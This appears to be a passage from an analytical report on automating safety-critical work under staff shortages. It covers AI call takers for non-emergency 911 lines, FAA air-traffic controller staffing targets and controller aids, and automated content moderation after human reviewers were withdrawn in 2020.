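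Throughout the call, the software checks for signs of an emergency. Police1 reported that in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, it is designed to transfer a call immediately when it recognises certain keywords, and that callers can ask for a person at any point. In *Have a non-emergency?* (Norcross, 2026), Brian Carrara, an assistant fire chief who helps run the Willamette Valley centre, said that a gunshot in the background or saying "dispatcher" three times would also trigger a transfer. He said the system could detect anxiety in a caller's voice and ask about it. That would help with callers who understate the danger, though not with those who have learned to sound calm.

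If the software detects an emergency, it passes the call to a dispatcher. In Clark County, Washington, the dispatcher also receives the details the software has gathered, so the caller does not have to start again, according to *Meet AVA*, an announcement by the county's dispatch agency, CRESA. The caller has still lost the time spent talking to the software. If every dispatcher is busy, the caller must wait again, and this wait will be short only if the centre puts transferred emergencies ahead of routine calls.

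The software finishes some calls itself. It may take a report, text the caller a link or transfer the call to another department. La Crosse County's software sends questions about parking tickets to the town that issued them. This can move work from the dispatch centre to a town clerk, and at night nobody may answer the clerk's phone. The centre would record the call as handled whether or not anyone answered.

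### What the deployments report

AI call takers have spread quickly. When Stateline counted, fewer than a dozen localities were using or testing AI in their 911 centres, but by the summer of 2026 Aurelian alone worked with more than 50 agencies, according to Keenan. Milwaukee Magazine reported that Aurelian's system, Ava, had answered more than 50,000 calls in La Crosse and Waukesha counties. Brown County, also in Wisconsin, started using Ava in October 2026, after receiving about 160,000 non-emergency calls the year before (Charniak, 2026, *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*).

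A survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, published on 4 December 2026, found that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, in *Survey*). That figure includes centres that were only considering AI, so actual use could be much lower. It also covers every kind of AI, including transcription and translation. Respondents thought centres should start with those tasks and with non-emergency calls.

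Reports from the deployments mostly give the number of calls the software has handled. CBS News reported that it had handled 35,000 calls in Lake County, Indiana. If one call in 1,000 was an emergency, only 35 of those calls tested whether the software could recognize one. Even if it caught all 35, it could still plausibly miss up to about 8% of emergencies.

The Sparks department received 160,000 calls in 2025, 71% of them non-emergencies, and was operating at minimum staffing. Its dispatchers helped write the rules for when the AI assistant should transfer a call, and the department tested them for four months. In its first two weeks, the assistant handled about 1,500 calls, a quarter of the non-emergency total, and spent 50 hours talking. That is about three and a half hours a day, or 15% of the time of one post staffed around the clock. This is useful help for a small centre, but less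 than one might expect from the number of calls.

The department's manager in Sparks said that dispatchers were answering far fewer robocalls, a saving that carries almost no risk. The manager also said that dispatchers had noticed a difference during busy periods. But the department still planned to check whether the software was routing calls correctly, and the article, part of a sponsored series, gives no 911 answer times from before or after the launch.

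Waiting was a much bigger problem at the Willamette Valley centre, which takes around 500,000 calls a year for 32 public safety agencies and was leaving non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes. In spring 2026 it began testing an AI call taker on six non-emergency lines. After about a month, the software was handling 60.7% of calls, which pleased Carrara because the centre had wanted at least 40%.

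A target like that rewards software for transferring fewer calls to people, even if some of the calls it keeps are emergencies. A second target, for the share of emergencies transferred, would help prevent this. Carrara gave no figures for missed emergencies or for 911 answer times. The test probably shortened the wait for people with noise complaints, which was its stated purpose.

In Monterey County, California, the AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call taker. In *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US government telecommunications agency NTIA, the county's 911 director described this as a 30.31% improvement in efficiency, but the figure is the share of calls resolved. The system probably resolved the shortest calls, in which case it saved less than 30% of call takers' time. It cost the county $1,000 a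 month or less, which is at most about 34 cents for each call it resolved.

Willamette Valley's software handles twice the share of calls that Monterey County's does, but this does not mean it is twice as good, because centres receive different mixtures of calls and may not count a call as handled in the same way. Officials in Salt Lake County describe about 70% of their non-emergency calls as routine questions, while Fairfax County, Virginia, puts the share of simple questions and requests for information at just over 30%.

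Fairfax County was the most cautious. On 19 August 2025 it briefly tried an AI system on some calls to its non-emergency line. The system worked in English and Spanish and handled only matters that did not need police, firefighters or an ambulance. If the test went well, the county planned to move on to reports of minor damage and of thefts that had happened days earlier. This order is sensible because a mistake about a permit does little harm. But a test limited to harmless calls cannot show how well the software recognises dangerous ones. The county announced the test the same day, without results.

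Any of these centres could easily publish better evidence, because their phone systems already record how long each 911 caller waits. Emergencies that the AI misses are harder to find, but a centre could estimate their number by running the AI alongside human call-takers before launch.

### Staffing and the Onondaga lawsuit

Managers and suppliers say AI call takers do not replace people. Brown County's director said staffing levels would not change. Keenan told WCPO, "We've not taken a single job in the US."

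That may be true, but a centre with a quarter of its posts vacant can shrink permanently without dismissing anyone. The number of posts filled a year later would therefore be a better test than the number of lay-offs.

The choice also affects how hard the remaining work is. Brandon Abley of the National Emergency Number Association warned that dispatchers' mental health could suffer if AI takes the routine calls and leaves them with more emergencies. The number of emergencies each dispatcher takes depends on staffing. If the same ten people stay on duty, each takes as many as before, with more time to recover in between. If the centre cuts two of the ten posts, each remaining dispatcher takes 25% more emergencies, with fewer easy calls in between.

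The Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), which represents Onondaga County's dispatchers, sued in October 2026 to stop the county from using AI to answer certain non-emergency calls (Moss, *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*, 2026). The union says state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software (Police1, *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls*, 2026).

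That description matches New York's LOADinG Act. The text of an amending bill, New York State Senate's *A. 9487*, forbids any use of AI that results in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" of a county. It separately forbids uses that cause employees to lose their jobs, hours or wages. The union could therefore win without showing that any dispatcher had lost any of these.

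The protection's start date could matter if the software was already taking calls by then. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates it to 19 December 2025. Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history of the law by a conservative think tank, says legislators extended it to counties in February 2026. Both may be right, because the bill's text backdates the extension to the day the earlier act took effect. The law expires in July 2028.

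The county's account of its plans may help the union. Onondaga County (2025) recorded in the minutes of a June 2025 committee meeting that staff were transferring requests for information to a person on another line, and that these calls would now go to a computer service that "sounds like a real person". This looks like the transfer of an existing duty, but the law protects only the duties of public employees, and the person on the information line may have worked for somebody else. The union's case is probably stronger for calls to the centre's own ten-digit numbers.

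Before the union sued, county spokesperson Justin Sayles told Central Current that the centre had a significant staffing shortage and that the technology, which would cost $350,000 that year, was one way to limit burnout. Slow answering seems to have been less of a problem. *Workplace Reclassifications & Advancing Technological Infrastructures in 911 Operations* reports that the centre received 523,660 emergency calls in 2024 and answered 911 calls in an average of 9.78 seconds. Some callers may have waited much longer, but the average leaves little room for a dramatic improvement. The county's argument therefore depends mainly on whether dispatchers become less exhausted, which the county could measure through sick leave, overtime and resignations.

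The Manhattan Institute objects that the law blocks useful automation even when no employee would lose a job or pay. This objection is serious for a centre that cannot fill its vacancies. The law would prevent software from answering a question about office hours in place of a dispatcher on a double shift, but its clause on existing duties does not require the county to hire anyone. A promise to keep every funded post open would address the loss of staff more directly. The union might reasonably reply that such promises rarely survive budget cuts, and that a ban on transferring duties is easier to enforce.

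The Manhattan Institute had found no formal disputes under the law when it wrote, so the Onondaga case may be among the first. A ruling on whether the county may use the software would not settle whether it is safe.

A similar dispute in Hamilton County, Ohio, began before the system was running. The union sent a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026, arguing that the county could not introduce an AI call taker without bargaining over it, and the county put its plans on hold. Managers there and in Sparks gave much the same reason for wanting the software, but the Sparks dispatchers helped set its rules, and their manager said they were eager for it to start.

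### Alerts during emergency calls

AI can also assist on the emergency line while a person handles the call. Onondaga County uses software to transcribe 911 calls as they happen, but a call taker still takes notes and writes the messages to emergency crews. The centre keeps the recording, the notes and the transcript separately so that staff can compare them. Winters approved of the extra records but asked which one the centre would act on if they differed.

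A more ambitious tool alerts the dispatcher to what may be wrong with the patient. In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient may die within minutes unless someone starts chest compressions. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to do them. An arrest is difficult to recognise because the patient may still gasp, and a frightened caller may report this as breathing.

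In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, Blomberg and colleagues tested software that analysed live emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. When the software flagged a call, the dispatcher was randomly assigned either to see an alert or to handle the call as usual. The software was good at recognising arrests, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who saw none.

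Part of the explanation is that the software and the dispatchers tend to recognise the same arrests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software flags 100 arrests and dispatchers would have recognised 90 of them anyway. The alerts can then help only ten patients. If dispatchers act on three of those ten alerts, recognition rises from 90% to 93%. A trial would need about 1,350 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. The alerts can therefore matter a great deal to a few patients even if a trial finds no statistically significant effect.

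How dispatchers respond to the alerts probably matters too. Cardiac arrests are such a small share of emergency calls that most alerts will be false even if the software rarely makes mistakes, and people learn to discount a warning that is usually wrong. The alert also appears while the dispatcher is listening to a caller who may have just said that the patient is breathing. An alert would be more useful if it prompted a specific action, such as asking the caller to put a hand on the patient's stomach and say so each time it rises.

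The same recognition software would carry very different risks on the non-emergency line. In Copenhagen a dispatcher was on every call and still had a good chance of recognising a cardiac arrest that the software missed. When an AI call taker answers alone and misses the signs, the caller may get only a text message with a link.

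## Air traffic control: staffing targets and controller aids

An air traffic service, unlike an emergency call centre, can limit how much work arrives. When a facility has too few controllers for a busy period, the FAA holds flights back until the staff on duty can handle them, so passengers usually experience a shortage as delay. The National Academies found that 19 of the largest US facilities had fallen 15% below their staffing targets. Those facilities handled 27% of commercial flights and accounted for 40% of all delays, although storms and airline problems also cause many delays at big airports.

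In May 2026 the FAA lowered the number of certified controllers it says it needs from 14,633 to 12,563, according to AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Hiring Plan* (2026). With about 11,000 certified controllers in post, this cut the official shortage from roughly 3,600 to 1,600 without adding any controllers. The agency said "modern staffing models and scheduling tools" would let the smaller number keep the skies safe, according to Cooper's *FAA slashes hiring target*. Nearly all of the cut comes from changing one number in a formula, not from technology taking over the work of 2,000 people.

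### How the target fell by 2,070

The FAA first estimates how many controllers a facility needs on a busy day. It then multiplies by an availability factor, because controllers have days off, take leave and spend some of their working time away from traffic:

availability factor = (paid hours a year ÷ hours available for traffic duty) × (7 ÷ 5)

The last term is there because each controller works five days a week and the facility opens for seven.

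The old target came from a model that the FAA developed with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). The National Academies confirm that this model used a factor of 2.14. It started with 2,087 paid hours per controller and subtracted 384 hours of leave and 336 hours of other duties, such as training and meetings, which left 1,367. The FAA now uses a factor of 1.87, which implies about 1,562 available hours. The agency therefore expects each controller to be available for about 195 more hours a year, or about 24 eight-hour shifts.

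Changing only the factor would lower the old target by 1,846 posts to 12,787, which accounts for 89% of the 2,070-post cut. The rest may come from a return to the FAA's traditional model, which gives a slightly lower requirement for a busy day.

| Calculation | Controllers needed on a busy day | Availability factor | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint FAA-union model, 2024 | 6,838 | 2.14 | 14,633 |
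| Joint model with the new factor | 6,838 | 1.87 | 12,787 |
| Traditional FAA model, 2024 | 6,727 | 1.82 | 12,242 |
| Traditional model with the new factor | 6,727 | 1.87 | 12,579 |
| FAA plan, 2026 | not given | 1.87 | 12,563 |

The figure in the fourth row is within 16 controllers of the new target. The match could be partly coincidence, because traffic forecasts have changed since 2024 and the traditional model sets the numbers at some facilities without using the factor. But the two models differ by only 111 controllers on a busy day, so whichever one the FAA started from, the argument is mainly about how much time controllers need away from traffic.

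The calculation of staffing targets does not include AI. The factor depends on leave, training and meetings. The traditional model's busy-day requirement depends on estimates of how long each task takes a controller. Those estimates date from 2008 for towers, 2009 for approach control and 2015 for the centres that handle aircraft between airports. The National Academies point out that neither model predicts the effect of new technology. Even a tool that halved the work of handling a flight would not lower the target until somebody measured the tasks again. The FAA's plan mentions AI only for simulating traffic and balancing demand well before the day of departure, which is close to what the agency's SMART software already does.

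### The union's objections

NATCA said it had no part in the change, Daleo reports in *ATCs Left Out of FAA Staffing Model Change, Union Says*. The union told PolitiFact it was "surprised" by the basis for the new plan. A year earlier, the FAA and NATCA had signed an agreement to use the joint model in the agency's 2025 workforce plan (FAA and NATCA, 2025). The agreement did not clearly bind the FAA in 2026, but it helps explain the union's surprise.

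The FAA replies that it based the target on the National Academies' review, which Congress had ordered, and that the new factor measures controllers' time more accurately. The review only partly supports the agency's position.

NATCA's main complaint about the traditional model is that it relies on poor timekeeping records. It argued that the joint model instead allows for the leave controllers earn and the duties their contract and FAA orders require. The reviewers agreed that the records were incomplete. Some controllers log other duties as available time, and timesheets don't record training that a facility skipped because it was too busy. Managers and union representatives told the reviewers that some facilities had skipped or rushed training. Because the records omit work that overstretched controllers had no time to do, a staffing target calculated from them will tend to preserve the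 shortage.

The joint model probably errs in the other direction. It assumes that controllers cannot do any of their other duties in quiet periods, even though both models base staffing on a day busier than 90% of days. The reviewers concluded that its 336 hours were most likely too many and that the 200 hours in the FAA's records were probably too few. They also concluded that nobody knew the right number, and they recommended determining it.

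The FAA's new factor allows only about 40 hours more than the traditional model did, so the new target is near the low end of the plausible range. If controllers need just one more hour a week for training than the new factor allows, the FAA needs about 400 more controllers.

NATCA also blames the traditional model for the shortage itself. Its *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025) calls the model "the root cause of the staffing crisis", and AVBrief's *Union Says Peak Controller Hiring Will Continue* reports the union's view that a similar plan 12 years ago led to today's shortage. This argument is weaker. Between 2013 and 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers the traditional model called for, partly because of government shutdowns and the pandemic. Following the model would have produced a much larger workforce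 than the FAA has now.

The shortage is also uneven. About 30% of facilities are more than 10% below their targets under the traditional model, and another 30% are more than 10% above them. In an average year, 218 controllers transferred out of the overstaffed facilities, but only 45 of them went to understaffed ones. Raising the national target would not move controllers to the facilities that need them most.

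The union's best-known claim, repeated by Aerospace America, is that more than 41% of certified controllers work ten-hour days, six days a week, but this can't describe a typical fortnight. Two such weeks add up to 120 hours, and when the National Academies examined two-week timesheets for the first nine months of the 2024 financial year, only 6% showed even 96 hours or more. The 41% may include controllers who work such weeks occasionally. At nine facilities, though, including the large New York centre, more than a fifth of timesheets reached 96 hours.

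The lower target may make little practical difference for the next two years. The FAA is still increasing its hiring, to 2,400 trainees in 2028, and forecasts 11,312 certified controllers by the end of that financial year, 1,251 short of the new target. The target already affects which facilities count as short-staffed, and it will matter more when the FAA decides it can slow hiring.

No one knows whether 12,563 controllers would be enough for safety, or whether 14,633 would be safer. The reviewers could not establish how staffing affects close calls because the FAA keeps much of the relevant data confidential and had not opened it to the independent research that a 2014 review recommended.

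### Getting more from each shift

The other part of the FAA's plan is to use automated scheduling to raise the average time controllers spend directing traffic above five hours a shift, compared with 4.01 in 2025 and 4.68 in 2008. The agency also wants to reduce overtime, which cost $259 million in 2025.

On paper, a smaller improvement would be enough. If 11,000 controllers each spent 4.6 hours of a shift on traffic, slightly less than controllers did in 2008, they would provide as many hours as 12,563 controllers do at today's average.

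The tower in Columbus, Ohio, shows why this is plausible. Between 2019 and 2024, its traffic fell 8% and its certified staff grew 3%, but overtime rose 23%. According to an FAA analysis, the tower needed 18 to 22 controllers a day, depending on the day of the week, but it was scheduling 26 or 27. Some staff complained about compulsory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on the overtime days.

Other facilities have had the same problem as Columbus. The National Academies counted 71 where overtime per controller rose by an average of 82% even though traffic had fallen and staffing had improved. At another 82 facilities, traffic had risen and staffing had worsened, and overtime rose by 138%. Better schedules could help the first group a great deal, but the second group also needs more controllers.

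The average doesn't show when or where controllers have free time. A spare hour at dawn in Columbus doesn't help New York during the evening rush. Some free time is also worth keeping because it lets a supervisor open another position when traffic builds up.

An average of five hours is also ambitious because five hours is the maximum average in the traditional staffing model, which adds controllers at facilities that would otherwise exceed it. Facility averages in 2024 ranged from 2.98 to 5.08 hours, so under the plan the typical facility would work about as intensively as the busiest one did that year.

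Nobody has explained why time on traffic fell. FAA officials suggested to the reviewers that smoother traffic flow had made controllers more productive. If so, controllers may now handle more aircraft per hour than they did in 2008, and five hours on traffic could be more tiring than it was then. The FAA would need to measure workload as well as time before it relied on the extra hour.

The agency bought scheduling software in 2010 and tested it at two centres, apparently with success, but dropped plans for wider use in 2017. NATCA representatives said that the software had many bugs, conflicted with the labour agreement and took managers two weeks to learn. Headquarters kept using it, and found more than 4,000 breaches of fatigue rules in the schedules that facilities published for 2024. Good scheduling software could therefore give controllers more rest as well as more work. If the FAA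 used it to cancel unnecessary overtime shifts, it might bring more relief than any new tool on a controller's screen, without having to make decisions about aircraft.

### What controller aids do

The automated tools on a controller's screen do narrow jobs. A conflict warning, for example, projects the paths of aircraft forward and alerts the controller if two are likely to come too close. Some warnings cover the next minute or two, and others up to about 20 minutes. In the terms used earlier, this is a second opinion, because the controller is still watching the same aircraft.

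Electronic flight strips replace the paper slips on which controllers track each flight's route, height and instructions. When one controller updates a strip, colleagues can see the change without a phone call. Controllers can also send pilots standard instructions by text message, which the FAA calls Controller-Pilot Data Link Communication. This frees radio time and avoids mishearing, but it suits a route change better than an urgent turn because the controller has to wait for the pilot to read and answer.

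The FAA expects electronic flight strips and digital messaging to reduce workload and errors, but its plan includes no estimate of how much. Both tools mainly save clerical work and talking. A busy controller could spend the time saved watching the traffic, or a manager could assign the controller more traffic.

Conflict warnings carry more risk, because a controller may come to depend on them. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested this with experienced controllers in two simulator experiments published in 2005. In the first, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and reported less mental effort. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and controllers were less likely to detect a particular conflict when they used it than when they worked without it.

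This is automation bias in an experienced workforce. If the researchers had tested only a reliable aid, they would have missed it and recommended the aid without reservation. Despite the second experiment's results, an imperfect aid could still do more good than harm overall if controllers gain more from the conflicts it flags than they lose on the few it misses. Judging that requires data on how often the aid fails in real traffic, which a simulator can't provide.

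False alarms may do less damage in air traffic control than in other fields. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 conflict alerts from five US centres and judged nearly half of them to be false. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert sounded, which is consistent with a workforce that is watching closely and has time to act early. The findings are less reassuring about controllers who are too busy to notice a conflict before the alert.

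More advanced aids point out a problem and suggest a solution. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn reported in 2016 that controllers accepted a computer's advice more often when it matched their own way of solving a conflict. The matching advice was each controller's own earlier solution replayed, and they still sometimes rejected it. A tool that gives safe but unfamiliar advice may therefore save little time, because the controller has to decide whether to trust it while the aircraft keep moving.

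Virtual towers could directly reduce the number of people on duty. Controllers in a virtual tower watch an airport through cameras and other sensors, so they don't have to be on site. The National Academies give the example of two quiet airports that each need two controllers overnight. Two people in one virtual tower could conceivably cover both airports. That would save two posts on every night shift, but an emergency at one airport would take attention away from the other.

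### The automation planned after the 1981 strike

The FAA has tried to solve a controller shortage with automation before. In August 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking controllers. The agency kept flights operating with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike, and it restricted traffic while it trained replacements.

The FAA also drew up a plan to modernise the whole system. The central project, the Advanced Automation System, was meant to replace controllers' computers and workstations. In later stages, software would find conflict-free routes and take over much of the routine work of clearing aircraft along them, so that each controller could handle more flights. IBM won the main contract in 1988. Costs rose, the schedule slipped by years, and in 1994 the FAA cancelled or cut back most of the programme.

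Some of the research later led to a more modest tool for controllers at the centres. It checked for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and let controllers try out a route change before issuing it. The tool was useful, but controllers still made the decisions, and it was far from able to replace the missing staff.

The FAA therefore relied on the controllers it had hired after the strike to handle the traffic of the 1980s and 1990s. Because it hired so many of them at once, they also reached retirement together, with retirements peaking in 2007. If the FAA had hired fewer people because it expected automation, it would have been short of controllers for years. Today's software is far more capable, but controllers still take two to three years to train, so the FAA cannot wait to see whether a new system works before deciding how many to hire.

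### One controller, two positions

A tower or control centre divides its work into positions, each covering certain aircraft or a certain area. When traffic is light, a supervisor may combine two positions under one controller. This is ordinary and sensible, but it leaves less capacity to handle a surge in traffic or an equipment fault. The National Academies were particularly concerned that short-staffed facilities might combine positions when the controller needed help.

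On the night of 1 July 2002, a single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, an arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the computer system, the radar was running in a reduced mode without the usual visual conflict warning, and the main telephone lines were off.

A delayed airliner was approaching the small airport at Friedrichshafen, and the controller had to handle it from the second workstation. Meanwhile, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Controllers at a neighbouring centre saw the danger and tried to phone but could not get through.

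The Zurich controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the passenger jet to descend. The jet's collision-avoidance system then issued an instruction to climb, while the cargo plane's system issued one to descend. The jet's Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

A second controller, or one controller with a working visual warning, might have seen the conflict earlier, but Zurich had neither that night. The case is a strong argument against using a warning tool to justify leaving one person on duty, because that person will sometimes have to work without it. Managers could also have reduced the risk by postponing the maintenance or keeping the second controller at work until the technicians had finished.

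The conflict alert worked before the January 2025 collision at Washington. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, it was audible in the tower about 20 seconds before the collision, as the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. He then told them to pass behind it. The crew said they had the jet in sight and would keep clear, and he relied on that.

The NTSB concluded in January 2026 that the combined position had increased the controller's workload and weakened his awareness of the traffic. It also put much of the blame on a helicopter route that the FAA had allowed to run too close to the runway's approach path. Redesigning the route would have removed the hazard. An earlier or more urgent alert might have prompted the controller to order a turn, but he would still have had to react within seconds while very busy.

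Staffing totals can obscure this kind of overload. In September 2025, the Washington tower had 36 controllers and trainees against a new target of 30, according to the FAA. Only 26 of them were fully certified there. The tower was above its target by the first count and below it by the second, and neither count shows how many people were handling traffic on a particular evening.

The failures at Newark, New Jersey, were equipment failures. Controllers in New York handled the airport's approaching and departing flights until July 2024, when the FAA moved that work to Philadelphia, partly because it could not find enough controllers in New York. On 28 April 2025 the Philadelphia controllers lost radar and radio contact for up to about 90 seconds. Their radar screens went blank again on 9 May, but no aircraft collided in either outage.

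The move was meant to ease a staffing problem, but it left the controllers dependent on a long data link from New York. When the link failed, several controllers took leave to recover from the stress, which made the shortage worse. The FAA then limited flights at Newark. A conflict warning would not have helped during the blackouts, because it needs the same radar data that the controllers had lost, and an AI tool that used those data would have failed too.

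New equipment and a second data link can make such failures rarer. A different kind of aid might help controllers who are covering more than one position. In 2024 a panel of fatigue experts, whose work the National Academies describe, suggested that the FAA look at ways to monitor these controllers in real time. Software could count the aircraft and radio calls each controller was handling and warn the supervisor when the load grew too high. It would not need to direct traffic, and after a false alarm the supervisor would only have to glance around the room. A warning could help only if another controller was free to take over the second position, as one was in Washington.

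## Content moderation: what happened when human reviewers were withdrawn

Hospitals, call centres and control towers usually add automation while their staff carry on working, so it is hard to tell how much the staff and the automation each contribute. Online platforms went through nearly the opposite test in March 2020, when the pandemic led the largest companies to send most of their moderators home at short notice and rely more on software.

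The withdrawal of reviewers was a natural experiment. It was sudden and had nothing to do with the quality of the software, so comparing the months before and after is more informative than usual. But all the big platforms lost reviewers at about the same time, so none of them can serve as a control. People under lockdown may also have posted more, and posted different things.

### Opposite results at YouTube and Instagram

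YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, up from 5.6 million in the previous quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000.

By contrast, Facebook acted on fewer posts containing some of the most dangerous material on Instagram, which it owns. It acted on 1.3 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the first quarter of the year and 277,400 in the second, a fall of 79%. The number for child nudity and sexual exploitation fell by about half.

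The two companies used people at different points in the process. At YouTube, software flags videos that may break the rules and people then decide. YouTube says in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* that its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. Without enough reviewers, it could either flag only as many videos as they could check, which would leave more harmful ones online, or let the software remove videos by itself. It chose the second and knowingly accepted more mistakes, especially on extremism and child safety. To soften the effect, it did not issue strikes, the penalties that can close a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident they broke the rules.

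For suicide and child exploitation content, Facebook's software copied decisions made by people. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, said that automation extends one reviewer's decision to many more pieces of content. Suppose that each decision lets the software remove 20 copies of a post. A reviewer who finds 100 violations would then account for 2,100 removals, including copies, and the platform would lose all of them when that reviewer stops working. The software could still match material that reviewers had already judged, but it would miss new material.

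Facebook also could not simply move this work to reviewers' homes. Rosen said the images were too graphic to review with family members around, so the company brought a small number of reviewers back to the office. It used AI to rank posts by severity so that those who were working saw the worst ones first.

Facebook's removals rose, as YouTube's had, where its software could act without a new human decision. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) attributed the jump in hate speech removals to better detection in English and more automation in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. The table combines figures from that report, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*.

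| Posts the company acted on, 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram, child nudity and exploitation | about 1 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook, child nudity and exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
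| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

The recovery on Instagram is the best evidence that the loss of reviewers caused the fall. The numbers dropped when reviewers left, then rose to their old level as reviewers came back. Better software may have contributed to the recovery, but it is unlikely to explain both changes.

Facebook's own figures for suicide and self-injury are less convincing. They fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 in the second quarter, but they had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, before the pandemic could have had much effect. Child exploitation removals rose on Facebook but halved on Instagram, and the company did not explain why. Perhaps more of the material on Facebook consisted of copies that the software could already detect.

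Removals are also a poor measure of harm. Instagram might have removed fewer posts about suicide partly because people posted fewer. A better measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to material that breaks the rules. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives the prevalence of suicide and self-injury content only as "less than 0.05%" of views, so views of such posts could have multiplied without exceeding that limit. The company published no second-quarter estimates for violent content or adult nudity because it had prioritized removing harmful posts over measuring them. The shortage of reviewers therefore left the company less able to check its software while it was relying on that software more.

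### How many of YouTube's removals were wrong?

YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos after appeals in the second quarter, up from about 41,000 in the first. There were only 325,000 appeals, under 3% of removals, and half of them succeeded. The error rate could therefore be put at 1.4% if all removals are counted, or at half if only appealed removals are counted.

Neither figure is the true error rate. The first leaves out every mistake that nobody appealed, while the second covers only people who thought an appeal was worth making. The relationship between them is:

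share of removals that were wrong = share of removals reinstated ÷ share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appealed and won

YouTube knows the first number on the right, but nobody knows the second.

| If this share of wrongly removed videos came back on appeal | then this share of removals was wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 2.8%, the same as the appeal rate for all removals | 50% |

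The true rate was almost certainly at least 1.4%, since YouTube had little reason to reinstate videos that broke its rules. It was probably below 50%, because people whose videos broke no rule have more reason to appeal than people who knowingly posted something forbidden. It could be above 50% only if people whose videos followed the rules were less likely to appeal than people whose videos broke them.

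YouTube's remark about its reviewers helps narrow this range. If they normally clear millions of flagged videos a quarter, they clear at least two million. If the software removed half of those without review, a million removals would have been wrong, or 9% of the total, and about five videos would have stayed down wrongly for each one that YouTube reinstated. Half is a guess, but it shows that the error rate could easily have been several times the share reinstated.

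The change in the error rate between quarters is easier to estimate than the rate itself. Reinstatements rose from 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. If uploaders whose content was wrongly removed were as likely to appeal as before, the error rate about doubled and the number of mistakes roughly quadrupled. The real increase may have been larger, because uploaders who received no strike had less reason to appeal.

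Appeals data also cannot show how much safety YouTube gained in return. If every wrongly removed video was appealed and reinstated in both quarters, YouTube correctly removed about 5.7 million more videos than before and wrongly removed only 120,000 more. If uploaders were equally likely to appeal whether the removal was right or wrong, it correctly removed about 1.5 million more and wrongly removed 4.3 million more. The first result would be an excellent tradeoff in an emergency, but the second would be hard to defend outside the most dangerous categories of content.

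Correct automatic removals seem to have wider benefits. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments. They compared what followed comments that scored just above the cut-off for automatic action with what followed those just below it. Such comments are nearly alike, so later differences are probably due to the software's action. In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people. Hiding comments had little effect. Cheng worked for Facebook's parent company, but the method is much stronger than comparing one quarter with another.

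Facebook's appeals data for 2020 are even less useful than YouTube's for counting mistaken removals, because the company largely stopped reviewing appeals. EFF, a US digital rights group, found that Instagram restored 16,200 posts in the first quarter after appeals against removal for child exploitation, but only ten in the second. This drop does not show that Instagram's software made fewer mistakes.

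On Facebook, the company restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, without reviewing appeals. That was 6% of removals in the category, about twice the share restored in the previous quarter. The increase suggests that automation was making many more mistakes in this category, although the company did not say why it restored the posts.

A platform can estimate its error rate properly by randomly sampling what it removed and having people judge each item again. If about one removal in ten is wrong, a sample of roughly 860 is enough to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. Even a badly depleted team could have checked that many videos. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now publishes such estimates. According to its *Precision* (2025), two people may judge the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. To find harmful posts that stayed online, a platform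 also has to sample what people view.

### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

In January 2025 Meta made the opposite choice to YouTube's in 2020 and cut back automated removals to allow more speech. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the US fell by half. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.09%, and that bullying and harassment also rose. Meta attributed the increase in violent content partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

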